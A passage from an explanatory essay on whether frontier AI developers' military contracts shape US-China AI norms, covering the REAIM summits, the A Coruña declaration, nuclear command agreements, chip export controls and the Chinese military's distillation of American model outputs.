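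American support weakened over a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 states endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed a blueprint in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States backed both, while China backed only the first. Neither country backed the outcome of the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026.

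Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration at first. RSIS counted 40 signatories later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* describes the declaration's 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Most careful developers say they support these modest commitments.

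Attendees told The Sun Malaysia that some states held back because of tension between the United States and its European allies, so the American refusal may have had more to do with diplomacy than with AI. It still weakens the argument that suppliers spread good norms, because the US government declined to endorse principles it had twice supported in similar forms, even though the Pentagon by then had contracts with all four frontier developers. If those developers could not keep their own customer in an agreement, they are unlikely to persuade China to join one.

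Companies attended the summit alongside governments and academics, according to the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). Their advice may have influenced the text, but no public account appears to trace any of the principles to a frontier developer's usage policy or military contract.

The clearest and narrowest agreement with China came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want anything else, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance. The United States had already adopted the rule in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, before frontier developers had begun classified work, so the developers cannot claim credit for the agreement. It is still worth having because it gives each side a commitment to hold the other to.

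After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on very powerful AI. Developers are often the first to know when a model behaves dangerously, so they could help officials decide which incidents to report, even without a military contract. It would be a sign of developers' influence if both governments adopted a provision that a developer had first used in practice, but the public announcements contain no such provision.

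### Keeping a lead without a military contract

The main alternative is to limit China's access to advanced chips. PLA units have asked for these chips directly. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware, including one in May 2025 for 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued that, for security reasons, the PLA could not rely on American chips. Many of the PLA's documents require domestic technology, but the requests for Nvidia chips show that his argument was at least too simple.

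Export controls are unlikely to keep 16 chips out of a country as large as China, but they matter more for the commercial developers whose models the PLA uses. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot needed about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take nearly 29 years. To finish in a few months, a developer would need thousands of chips, and a purchase of that size is harder to hide.

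It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models stayed within months of the frontier. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes this partly to open release, which lets Chinese developers build on one another's work. The controls may have kept China from catching up, pushed its developers to become more efficient, or both.

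The controls have also changed and leaked. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, and in November 2026 it announced new restrictions. Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, describes a Reuters investigation that found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion using restricted Nvidia chips. It also reports that the commission, in its latest annual report, judged Chinese chips still inferior to American ones. If so, enforcing the existing rules could do much to preserve the lead.

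A developer can also refuse to serve China's military and the companies linked to it. Anthropic cut off such firms, and Amodei says it also shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to misuse Claude. But refusal works only if the developer can recognise the customer. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found widespread use of distillation, in which researchers collect a strong model's answers and use them to train a smaller model they can run themselves.

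Some of those answers may date from before Anthropic's cut-off, so the review does not show that the refusal failed. But it shows that American developers can unintentionally strengthen the PLA through ordinary commercial products. An intermediary with an innocent-looking account can collect answers for a military laboratory. Developers can make this harder by checking who their customers are, watching for accounts that ask unusually many systematic questions, and warning one another about the methods they find.

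Defence work might help a developer protect its models from Chinese espionage, because officials may share more about the threat with a company whose staff have security clearances. But the government has its own reasons to warn any frontier developer that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model, even if the developer doesn't sell to the Pentagon.
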